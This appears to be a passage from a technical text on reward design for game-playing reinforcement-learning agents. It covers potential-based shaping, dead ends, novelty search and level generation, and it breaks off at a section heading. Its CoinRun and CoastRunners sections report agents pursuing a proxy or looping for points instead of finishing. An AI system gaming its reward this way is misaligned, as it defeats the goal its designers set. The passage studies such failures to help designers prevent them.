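*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on reward shaping, illustrates the mistake with four places in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between places loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each trip there and back therefore gains 1 point, and with no discounting and no time limit, enough trips earn more than reaching the goal. Klassen fixes this by also subtracting 3 points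 for every move in the wrong direction, so that a trip there and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the reward.

### Potential-based shaping

The general form of this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that expresses how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

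F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to the theorem, this addition doesn't change which policies are best, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to additions that don't have this form.

Three steps are enough to show why it works. The agent discounts the second addition by γ and the third by γ², so the additions sum to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

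As before, the middle terms cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) for an episode of N steps. The potential of the starting state is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect how policies compare. If γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero, the addition shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. In games with chance events, the same argument applies to average returns.

Conversely, according to Ng and colleagues, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy in some game, unless the designer knows more about the game. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.) Another distance reward may still work in a particular level, and a designer who knows the level can check it directly, as in the table above. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

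### What happens at the end of an episode

The last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), matters because the agent can influence where an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the second for any γ above about 0.1.

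The solution is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the final step, but found that this only moves the problem back by one step, because the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials.

In the corridor, suppose the flag pays 1 point, the potential is the player's position, and γ is 0.99. The designer sets the potential to zero at the flag but forgets to do the same at the 200-action cap. A player that stands on square 19 until action 200 keeps 0.99²⁰⁰ × 19, or about 2.5 points, while a player that goes straight to the flag earns about 0.83. The leftover potential makes waiting next to the flag the best policy, even though the designer used the correct formula on every step.

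Some learners treat a cap as an interruption and keep the estimated future reward in their targets, as the previous section described. For these learners, the last state should keep its ordinary potential. Shaping already lowers the learner's estimate for a state by that state's potential, so also setting the potential to zero would subtract an amount that the agent had never received. The potential at the cap should be zero for learners that count no reward after it.

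Setting the potential to zero at the end can produce strange-looking rewards. With position as the potential, each step to the right in the corridor adds a little under 1 point, and the step onto the flag then subtracts 19. Over the whole episode, the shaping adds up to zero, so the agent's incentive to finish has to come from the original reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) also point this out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the original reward is the same for every ending, no potential can make the agent prefer the flag to the pit.

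### Why the best policy can still be slow to learn

The theorem applies to the optimal policy, not to how long an agent takes to learn it. It therefore doesn't guarantee faster learning, which is the reason for using shaping.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potential. This kind of shaping therefore only guides the agent's early exploration, and its influence gradually fades as the agent gains experience.

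The best potential would be the true value of each state, which is the highest return the agent can still get from there. Every best action would then have a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action a negative one. The designer doesn't have these values but can approximate them. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

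Müller and Kudenko found that an agent can fail to learn a task even when given the true values as potentials. Their agent had to walk from one corner of a 25-by-25 grid to the opposite corner. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Shifting the starting estimates by 0.01 removed that problem.

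If the agent's estimates start at 1, every action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so it has to try them all. If they start at −1, a poor action with a slightly negative reward turns out better than estimated, and the agent repeats it. Starting estimates are difficult to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every state in which the episode continues, which has the same effect as shifting the estimates.

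The scale of the potential matters too. In the corridor with a flag worth 1 point and estimates starting at 0, their analysis requires potentials between 0 and 1. Position divided by 20 meets that condition. The step from square 19 to the flag then earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 points, and the fall from square 7 loses 0.35, so both have the right sign from the first attempt. If the potential is instead minus the remaining distance, square 7 has a potential of −13, and the fall earns 13 points of shaping because the potential jumps to zero when the episode ends. The best policy is still to finish, but the agent gets a large reward the first time it falls into the pit.

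Small steps cause another difficulty. If the potential is positive, a gain of δ receives a negative shaping reward whenever

δ < Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ

This never happens in the corridor, but in a game that measures position in pixels, a player at position 3,000 with γ = 0.99 has to advance more than 30 pixels in one action before the shaping reward turns positive. Müller and Kudenko write that this problem occurs at low potentials, but their inequality implies that it occurs at high ones. Smaller advances earn a negative shaping reward, though the agent can still learn the right policy because standing still is penalized even more.

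*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* suggests that the speed advantage can be small outside simple grids. It reports only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping for a simulated humanoid robot. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. This may be more useful to a designer than faster learning, because tuning the sizes of several reward terms takes many training runs.

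### The survival reward inside discounted distance

Plain net movement resembles potential-based shaping with position as the potential, and without discounting the two are the same on every step before the end. With a discount factor below 1 they differ:

x′ − x = (γx′ − x) + (1 − γ)x′

The first bracket is the potential-based reward. The second part is a survival reward that grows with the agent's position x′. The agent receives it on every step, whether or not it has moved. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.01 points per step on square 1 and 0.19 on square 19.

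A player standing still on square 19 gets a reward of zero, since x′ − x is zero. Potential-based shaping would subtract 0.19 points per step there, but the hidden bonus in the x′ − x reward cancels that penalty.

An agent far along a level therefore loses reward by going back. Suppose it has to retreat k squares, perhaps to fetch a key, and then return. It loses k points early and regains them later, when discounting has made them worth less. The trip lowers its discounted return by (1 − γᵏ)²/(1 − γ) points. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.9 points for ten squares and 40 for a hundred. Potential-based shaping adds no such penalty. A reasonable finish bonus can make up for the loss from a short retreat, but the loss from a long one can make the agent stay where it is, which matters for levels with dead ends such as the fork.

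An agent that stood on square x for ever would collect hidden reward with a discounted value of about x points. When the reward is plain net movement, the agent keeps its x points when the episode ends, so ending on a square is worth as much as standing there for ever. An agent that dies therefore loses only the progress it might still have made, and touching the flag is slightly better than waiting beside it.

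That balance no longer holds if the final step takes back the points already earned. This can happen by accident, for example if the game moves the player to the start of the next level before the program reads its position. The step onto the flag then counts as a move from 19 to 0 and loses 19 points. With γ = 0.99 and no cap, finishing earns 1.7 points in total, while standing on square 19 forever earns 17.4. A finish bonus must exceed 19 to make finishing worth more, and this threshold rises with the length of the level, unlike the threshold for the simple survival reward.

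The guarantee holds if the designer uses γx′ − x on every step and sets the potential to zero at the end. If the designer combines one formula for the steps with the other formula's treatment of the ending, the agent learns to avoid finishing.

### The reward in gym-super-mario-bros

Christian Kauten's gym-super-mario-bros (2018) is a widely used program that lets learning agents play Super Mario Bros. Its documentation, PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, assumes that the objective is to move as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying. The reward for each step is the sum of three terms, v + c + d:

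- v is the new horizontal position minus the old one. Steps to the left are negative, so pacing earns nothing.
- c is a penalty for each tick of the game clock, and it makes standing still a losing option.
- d is −15 when Mario dies and 0 otherwise.

The program then clips the total to the range from −15 to 15. The documentation gives no reason for this, but clipping limits how much a single step can count if the recorded position suddenly jumps.

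The formula for c contradicts its description. The formula subtracts the clock reading after the step from the reading before it, and according to the description, a tick makes the result negative. But the game's clock counts down, so the result is positive. A designer who copied the formula literally would reward Mario for letting time pass, which is a survival reward. DI-engine's *gym super mario bros*, a second description of the same environment, calls the term a negative reward meant to push the agent to reach the end faster, which is clearly the intention.

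The death penalty discourages risk less when the agent has more distance to gain. In the corridor, where the whole level is worth 20 points, a penalty of 15 would make waiting at the pit better than jumping until the player could clear it 52% of the time. Mario's levels are thousands of units long. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 gains 2 units per action beyond a pit and the clock ticks once every 24 actions. In discounted terms, the agent loses about 4 points by waiting, loses 15 if it jumps and fails, and gains nearly 200 if it jumps and succeeds. It should jump if it succeeds more than about 5% of the time. If a fall carries Mario 20 units forward on the steps before he dies, he is even 5 points better off at the moment of death, before clipping.

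Clipping can also stop losses and gains from cancelling, which is what makes net movement safe to reward. If something carried the player 20 units left in one step, the agent would lose only 15 points, and it could then earn 20 by walking back in smaller steps. A designer can check for this by finding the largest change in position that occurs in one step.

None of the three terms rewards reaching the flag. The program reports whether Mario got there, but this doesn't affect the reward, so a designer who cares about finishing has to add a bonus. Recording the terms separately also helps, because a single total may not show where the points came from. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a version of the same game, returns five separate numbers per step, for movement, time, death, coins and defeated enemies. Its penalty for dying is 25 instead of 15, and neither value is standard.

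### When moving closer leads nowhere

An agent rewarded for its straight-line distance to the goal may never reach it, even when reaching it gives the highest return. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied tasks in which the agent gets 1 point if it ends an episode at the goal and otherwise loses points equal to its final distance from it. Rewarding the final distance is the same as rewarding each reduction in distance along the way, apart from a constant, because the intermediate distances cancel in the sum. Only reaching the goal gives a positive score, so the reward function ranks the outcomes correctly.

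The paper's simplest example is a circular track bent so that one part passes near the goal without leading to it. The agent moves along the track for five steps and is then rewarded according to its distance from the goal. From its starting position, it learns to move to that nearby part, and training settles there because any small change increases the distance. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this local optimum. Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, but a potential based on straight-line distance still directs an untrained agent to the same wrong spot.

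When the researchers marked the spot by hand as a place to avoid, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. In a larger game nobody knows where all such spots are, so they developed a method, Sibling Rivalry, that finds them during training. The agent plays two episodes with the same policy, start and goal. Each episode then treats the final position of the other as a place to avoid. An episode that reaches the goal still earns 1, and any other earns

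min(0, distance from the other's final position − distance from the goal)

Suppose both episodes end at the same spot, 3 units from the goal. Each scores 0 − 3 = −3. If one instead takes a detour and ends 6 units from the goal but 7 from the other, it scores min(0, 7 − 6) = 0. The ordinary distance reward would have given it −6 and discouraged the detour. The method also usually leaves the closer episode out of training unless it reached the goal, so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat a near miss. A setting determines how close together the two episodes must end for the closer one to be included anyway. Once both episodes regularly reach the goal, the extra term has no effect and only the original reward for success remains.

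Trott and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional maze and on a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with five training runs per method. Agents trained with the ordinary distance reward never succeeded, while those trained with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in every run. Two methods designed for sparse rewards rarely found it. One adds a bonus for curiosity, and the other relabels failed episodes as if the place they reached had been the goal. The researchers also report success on building tasks in a Minecraft environment.

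These mazes suit the method because the researchers chose tasks where local optima interfere with the distance reward. The method requires complete episodes between updates, and control over the start and the goal so that two plays are comparable. A game level with a fixed start and a fixed flag meets the second condition. The distance can be a crude straight line, so the designer doesn't need a map.

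## Dead ends and other features of level design

A distance reward works well only where the direction it rewards matches the route. The two match throughout the corridor, but most game levels have stretches where the player must go back for a key, walk round a wall or leave a dead end. In those stretches, a reward for moving right penalizes the correct moves. A designer can respond by changing the reward function or the levels on which the agent trains.

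### Dead ends and trap states

The player can leave a dead end, such as the upper route of the fork level, by going back. A trap state is one from which the player can no longer reach the goal, although the episode continues. If a gate closed behind the player just past the drop, the upper route would become a trap.

An agent in a dead end can still finish, so training can teach it to walk out if the reward makes that worthwhile. An agent in a trap can no longer affect the outcome. It made its mistake when it stepped through the gate, but the episode continues until the cap, so the learner has to connect the failure with a much earlier action. In the gated fork, an agent that walks straight to the wall arrives on action 16 and wastes the remaining 184.

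The designer can end the episode as soon as the agent is trapped, which saves the time it would otherwise spend stuck. Under a step penalty, however, ending early spares the agent the remaining penalties, so getting trapped needs its own penalty, just as dying does.

Recognizing a trap can be difficult. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, a box in a corner can never come out, but many traps are less obvious. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* that deciding whether a position is a trap can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. (They call trap states "dead ends".) They compared Sokoban search programs guided by neural networks. Trap states made up 22% of the positions encountered by Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method, and about 9% of those encountered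 by a method that plans towards intermediate positions several moves ahead.

The networks had learned from successful solutions, so the network that estimated the distance to the goal had no examples of trap states, from which the goal can't be reached. A game agent that learns only from recordings of people finishing a level would have the same gap. An agent that learns by trial and error can fall into traps and learn to avoid them, but each fall may use up most of an episode.

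### Turning back in the fork level

Suppose an agent walks past the drop, reaches the wall at square 16, then turns back and finishes the level. The table shows its undiscounted reward on each stretch under three of the distance measures described earlier.

| Reward | Start to wall (16 actions) | Wall to drop (13 actions) | Drop to flag (17 actions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net movement to the right | +16 | −13 | +17 | 20 |
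| Each new square, once | +16 | 0 | +4 | 20 |
| Reduction in remaining path length | −10 | +13 | +17 | 20 |

The totals are the same, but the agent at the wall faces very different choices. With net movement, it has to lose 13 points before it can gain 17. Without discounting, turning back is worth +4 and staying is worth 0, so it should turn back. With discounting, the losses count for more because they come first:

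value of turning back = [−(1 − γ¹³) + γ¹³(1 − γ¹⁷)]/(1 − γ)

This is about +1.5 at γ = 0.99 and −3.8 at γ = 0.95, and the sign changes at about 0.982. At γ = 0.95, an agent at the wall does best by staying there, and longer training won't change that. A large enough finish bonus would. The bonus arrives 30 actions later, and discounting removes more than three quarters of its value, so it has to be at least 17 points to make up for the loss of 3.8.

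A longer route beyond the dead end doesn't necessarily make retreating worthwhile. A retreat of k squares loses (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) points. Even if the agent could then run to the right for ever, it would gain only γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is more than the loss only if γᵏ is above one half. At γ = 0.99, a retreat of 69 squares or more therefore always loses more than it gains. The limit is 14 squares at γ = 0.95 and 693 at γ = 0.999. Potential-based shaping adds no such penalty, but with plain net movement the designer has to compare the deepest dead end in the level with this limit.

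From the start of the level, the lower route earns 20 points and the upper route 16. Both earn the same 16 points on the first 16 actions, and the lower route then earns four more, so it is better at every discount factor and a perfect planner never enters the dead end.

A learner may still enter the dead end. If the agent explores the upper route first, it may learn to collect 13 more points after square 3. When it later tries the drop, it has had no practice in the lower corridor and moves almost at random there, so it probably earns less than 13. Its estimated return for dropping then falls below that for walking on, and it tries the drop less often. The dead end is now a local optimum. With γ = 0.95, walking back out lowers the agent's return, so the agent can escape this optimum only by learning not to enter the dead end.

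A small change to the level would make the dead end score higher than the flag. If the wall stood at square 22 instead of 16, an agent standing there would have 22 points, two more than an agent that touched the flag. The designer would then need a finish bonus of more than 2 points to make even a perfect planner prefer the flag.

If the agent is rewarded only the first time it reaches each square, it no longer loses reward by going back. Turning back is now the best choice at every discount factor, but the agent has to take 26 unrewarded actions before it earns the last four points. From the wall, this reward is as sparse as one given only for winning. A player that steps left or right at random needs 182 actions on average to get back to the drop, and only 184 are left in the episode.

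The designer also has to decide what counts as new. If the program records only the furthest horizontal position, the table applies. If it counts squares on the upper and lower routes separately, an agent earns more by visiting the dead end before finishing (33 points) than by going straight to the flag (20 points).

Measuring progress by remaining path length solves this problem, though designers rarely know that length in advance. The agent loses a point for every step past the drop and gains one for every step back, so the reward has the right sign everywhere in the level.

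### The Mario AI Championship

Dead ends also defeat programs that plan instead of learning. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, by Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, describes competitions they organised around Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. that generates its own levels. Competitors submitted controllers, programs that receive a grid of Mario's surroundings and choose one of 16 actions every 40 milliseconds. The organisers scored each controller by how far it got towards the goal on 40 levels.

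Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won against 14 other entries in 2009 with a controller that cleared every level. It used A*, a search algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Several competitors submitted controllers that had learned to play, but none performed nearly as well as those that used search.

The organisers noticed that no controller could handle a level with a dead end, so in 2010 they changed the level generator to include dead ends. Controllers based purely on search did worse than the year before, and none of the nine entries cleared all the levels.

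The search failed because its estimate had the same flaw as a distance reward. Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, describe the estimate in Baumgarten's controller as the time needed to reach the right-hand edge of the screen. By that estimate, positions deep in a dead end are closer to the goal than positions back at the junction, so the search tries them first. In the fork level this would add little searching, because the branch has only 13 squares. In Mario, the same spot counts as a different state for every speed and every arrangement of enemies, and 16 actions are available at each step. Five actions take a fifth of a second and allow about a million sequences. With unlimited time A* would have found the way out, but the controllers had to act before they had searched the whole branch.

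The 2010 winner was REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon of the University of Southern Maine. It used a set of rules to choose what Mario should do next and A* only to work out the button presses. The developers produced the rules beforehand with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the best. According to a course wiki at TU Berlin, REALM never planned further ahead than the length of one jump, so its searches stayed small.

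The competition tested planning, and the search controllers had no reward function to learn from, so the results don't show how well a learning agent would cope with the same levels. But the original Super Mario Bros. also has dead ends. When Beukman and colleagues ran Baumgarten's controller on ten of the game's levels, it couldn't finish some because the player had to go back to get past a barrier.

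### Going backwards in Sonic the Hedgehog

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes an OpenAI test for learning agents based on three Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player runs through large levels full of loops, doors and levers. The test rewards net movement to the right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points. A time bonus of up to 1,000 points falls steadily to zero at the cap of 4,500 time steps, about five minutes of play. The researchers note that an agent with a discount factor may hardly benefit from a bonus that comes so late.

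They also warn that the reward can be deceptive. In the second act of Labyrinth Zone, the player runs right, has to go a long way back to the left, and then runs right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 time steps, to get back to the earlier total reward. One of their agents used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value and one 450 steps away for 1%. By the calculation for the fork level, if a retreat lasts more than about 4.6 seconds, later rewards could never make up for the reward lost at that discount factor, assuming that the player moves equally fast in both directions.

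Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their agents on a different reward, given only when the player got further right than before in the same episode, so going back no longer reduced the total. They report a sizable improvement for one algorithm but add that the new reward still gives the agent no information about when or how to go back, which is the same weakness as in the fork level.

The table gives the average scores on 11 test levels. PPO and Rainbow, two standard learning algorithms, each played every test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours. Their scores are averaged over all that play, including the early attempts. The four human players practiced for two hours on other levels, then played each test level for one hour.

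| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Humans | 7,438 |
| PPO, already trained on other levels | 3,128 |
| Rainbow, already trained on other levels | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| JERK, a simple script | 1,904 |
| PPO | 1,489 |

JERK has a fixed rule for dead ends. It ignores the screen and runs right for 100 time steps, jumping now and then. If its total reward hasn't gone up, it runs left for 70 time steps and tries again. As training goes on, it replays its best sequences more often. JERK beat a PPO agent that had no prior training, which the researchers attribute to JERK's perfect memory and its way of exploring.

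In one level, the first act of Hydrocity Zone, JERK averaged 2,613 points and Rainbow 886. At the end of training, Rainbow scored exactly 867.2 in all three runs, with or without practice on other levels. The paper doesn't explain why, but the identical scores suggest that the Rainbow agents all stopped at the same obstacle, and that JERK, a script that turned back whenever its reward stalled, got well past it.

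OpenAI then ran the *Retro Contest* (2018), in which 229 teams submitted agents. The organisers tested the ten best on 11 new levels built by experienced level designers. The winning team scored 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's own best agent on the same levels. The winners started from OpenAI's method and made several changes, including a reward for reaching screens the agent had not seen before, so the result doesn't show how much that reward contributed. The scores measure the methods of 2018, so they don't show the limits of later ones.

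### A maze in which distance misleads

The Sonic agents faced many difficulties besides going backwards. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) isolated the effect of dead ends with two mazes that had branches leading close to the goal and then stopping. A simulated robot had to reach the goal within a fixed time. It could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steered it.

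An evolutionary algorithm improved the network. One version selected robots that ended close to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another, called novelty search, ignored the goal and selected robots that ended far from where others had ended. It scored each robot by the average distance from its end position to the nearest ones in the current population and an archive of earlier positions. A third version selected robots at random. Each version had up to 250,000 attempts per run.

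| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, selecting robots by their distance to the goal worked but was slow, taking about 56,000 attempts on average, compared with 18,000 when selecting for novelty. In the hard maze, where the robot had to spend a long time far from the goal, selection by distance did no better than random selection. Most robots gathered at the ends of the misleading branches, the same kind of local optimum that trapped Trott and colleagues' agents.

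Novelty search avoids this because a second robot that ends at the same wall scores almost nothing. In the fork level, plays that end at square 16 would soon score low, and the search would favour any plays that end in the lower corridor, whether or not they are closer to the flag.

The advantage depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could always end somewhere new by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and selection by distance in 2, a difference that was not significant. A designer who replaces distance with novelty therefore still has to make sure the level has few irrelevant places to explore. These experiments used novelty to choose between whole networks. The next section covers the further problems of using it to reward an agent that learns from individual actions.

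### CoinRun

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even from a correct reward function if the training levels never distinguish that behavior from the right one.

CoinRun is a simple platform game designed to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the player starts on the far left, a coin lies on the far right, and the obstacles in between kill the player on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the game rewards winning directly, without a proxy.

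Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end until they reliably got it, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

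The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went straight through and kept going right, so their goal was neither the coin nor the wall.

The reward function has the right optimum, and the agents did very well in training. The fault appears only on new levels, where they score poorly by the same reward function. Ng's Optimization Verification test would therefore mislead a designer who ran it on a new level. A person who fetched the coin would score higher than the agent, which would suggest that the learning algorithm is at fault, although the simplest repair is to change the training levels.

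Langosco and colleagues tried that fix and found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents pursue the coin much more often. Randomizing it in more levels increased the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

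Small changes to a level aren't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it, so measuring the fault requires care. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59% of the levels in a test of this kind, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

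### Levels that separate the proxy from the goal

The CoinRun experiments suggest that designers should include levels in which the proxy and the goal require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the true goal. Otherwise the level is non-distinguishing, and training on it can never discourage an agent from maximising the proxy.

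By this criterion, the original fork level is non-distinguishing for undiscounted net movement despite its dead end, because only reaching the flag earns the full 20 points. Moving the wall to square 22 makes the level distinguishing. A designer needs a distinguishing level to tell whether an agent has learned to reach flags or to move right.

Distinguishing levels may not be enough if they are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training usually stops within some margin ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, that agent counts as fully trained.

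Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. With levels drawn at random, agents pursued the true goal only once distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

They then tried methods that favor training levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods show it those levels more often. In the game where the cheese usually lay in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer.

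The program usually doesn't know the best possible return, so the practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, where the agent rarely got a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, one method using this estimate did worse than random choice. A version that calculated the true best return did much better, but it requires a program that can solve every level.

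### Checking and generating levels

A designer who varies levels must also make sure the player can finish them. For a level as small as the fork, a program can list every square the player can reach from the start and check that the flag is among them. Repeating the check from each of those squares also finds every trap state. In a game with momentum and moving enemies, the list becomes too long, and the designer may have to rely on a program that tries to play the level. A level is solvable if the program finishes it, but it may also be solvable if the program fails, as when Baumgarten's controller got stuck in levels that Nintendo had published.

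Solvable levels can differ greatly in how misleading they are. Beukman and colleagues tested two measures of this on mazes. The first is the share of squares that lie in dead ends. To classify a square, the program blocks the shortest path from the start to that square and checks whether the player can still get from it to the goal. In the fork level, 13 of the 34 squares (38%) are in the dead end. The second measure is the number of positions A* examines away from the best path, divided by the number of positions the player can reach.

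Neither measure is reliable enough to use alone. The A* measure distinguished easy mazes from harder ones but didn't separate the three hardest of five difficulty grades. The two measures had a correlation of only −0.17 on about 4,000 mazes. Neither accounts for the reward function. For an agent with a distance reward, a more direct measure would be the most reward it ever has to lose on the shortest path to the flag, starting from any square it can reach. This is 0 in the corridor and 13 in the fork level, and the designer can compare it with the loss the discount factor allows.

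Programs can now generate suitable levels during training. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, which generates small grid levels together with tasks such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When a program picks the level and the task independently at random, most combinations are impossible, for instance because the task mentions a door and the level has none. Choosing only tasks about objects in the level helps, but the key to a door may still be out of reach. The researchers note that guaranteeing a task can be completed may require solving each problem while generating it.

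ATLAS does not need a guarantee that its problems are solvable, because it selects for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. Both returns are zero on an impossible problem, so the problem drops out of training. ATLAS keeps problems with high regret and makes small changes to them, such as adding a room, moving an object or adding a step to the task. Agents trained with ATLAS did substantially better on a large random test set than agents trained on purely random problems, which solved almost none of it. One version started with single-room levels containing one object and relied only on these changes to make them harder. It also performed well on 150 hand-designed problems.

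The same selection rule could work against a designer who wants an agent to learn about dead ends. Like the practical method in the maze games, ATLAS uses the highest return it has seen as its estimate of the best possible return. A solvable level that the agent has never finished therefore has the same estimated regret as an impossible one. If a dead end is so long that the agent never gets out, ATLAS may discard the level the agent could learn the most from, unless it builds up to that level gradually through easier ones.

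## Checkpoints, game score and novelty as rewards

Counting actions and measuring distance both fail in levels where the player has to double back, and many games have no flag to measure a distance from. In these cases, designers reward other things a program can detect, such as points, places the agent reaches for the first time, or screens it hasn't seen before. None of these favours a direction, so the agent loses no reward by walking out of a dead end. The usual problem is that an agent that can earn the same reward repeatedly may do that instead of finishing.

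### CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which the player scores by hitting targets along the course but earns nothing for getting around it. OpenAI included the game in an internal set of racing tests, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

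OpenAI reports that the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally. Maximizing the score therefore led to the wrong behavior, and longer training would only have improved the boat's timing.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. The reward function itself looks harmless, so a designer can't judge a points reward without also looking at the level where it will be used.

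OpenAI suggested research into having agents copy human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or learn from many racing games that finishing usually matters. It also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. A designer who can edit the reward function could fix the problem more directly by rewarding each target only once.

### When a loop pays more than finishing

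Suppose an agent can repeat some behaviour that earns r points per action. It has T actions left, and finishing now would earn F points. Without discounting, looping until the cap beats finishing now when

r × T > F

In this example, the corridor has a coin on square 5 worth 3 points. The coin reappears six actions after each collection, so waiting for it earns half a point per action. The flag is worth 50 points. An agent that first collects the coin on action 5 has 195 actions left and three obvious plans.

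| Plan after the first coin | Further points |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the flag | 50 |
| Stay with the coin until the cap | 96 |
| Collect the coin 30 more times, then go to the flag | 140 |

If the flag were worth more than 96 points, going straight to it would score more than staying until the cap. The last plan would still score more than either, because an agent that leaves at the right moment collects both the coins and the flag. As with the survival reward, a bigger bonus would make the agent reach the flag eventually, but wouldn't make it get there sooner.

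Discounting removes the advantage of delay if the flag's reward is large enough. It also replaces the time left with an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) actions, or 100 at γ = 0.99. At that discount factor and without a cap, staying with the coin for ever is worth 48.8 points. The flag is 15 actions away, so its 50 points are worth only 43.4, and the agent stays with the coin. Going to the flag at once is best if it gives more than about 56 points, or more than about 506 at γ = 0.999.

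The designer can also make the coin worth less, make it reappear more slowly, or shorten the episode. But all these adjustments require knowing which loop in the level earns the most reward, and in CoastRunners the agent found that loop before the designers did.

### Shields that grow back

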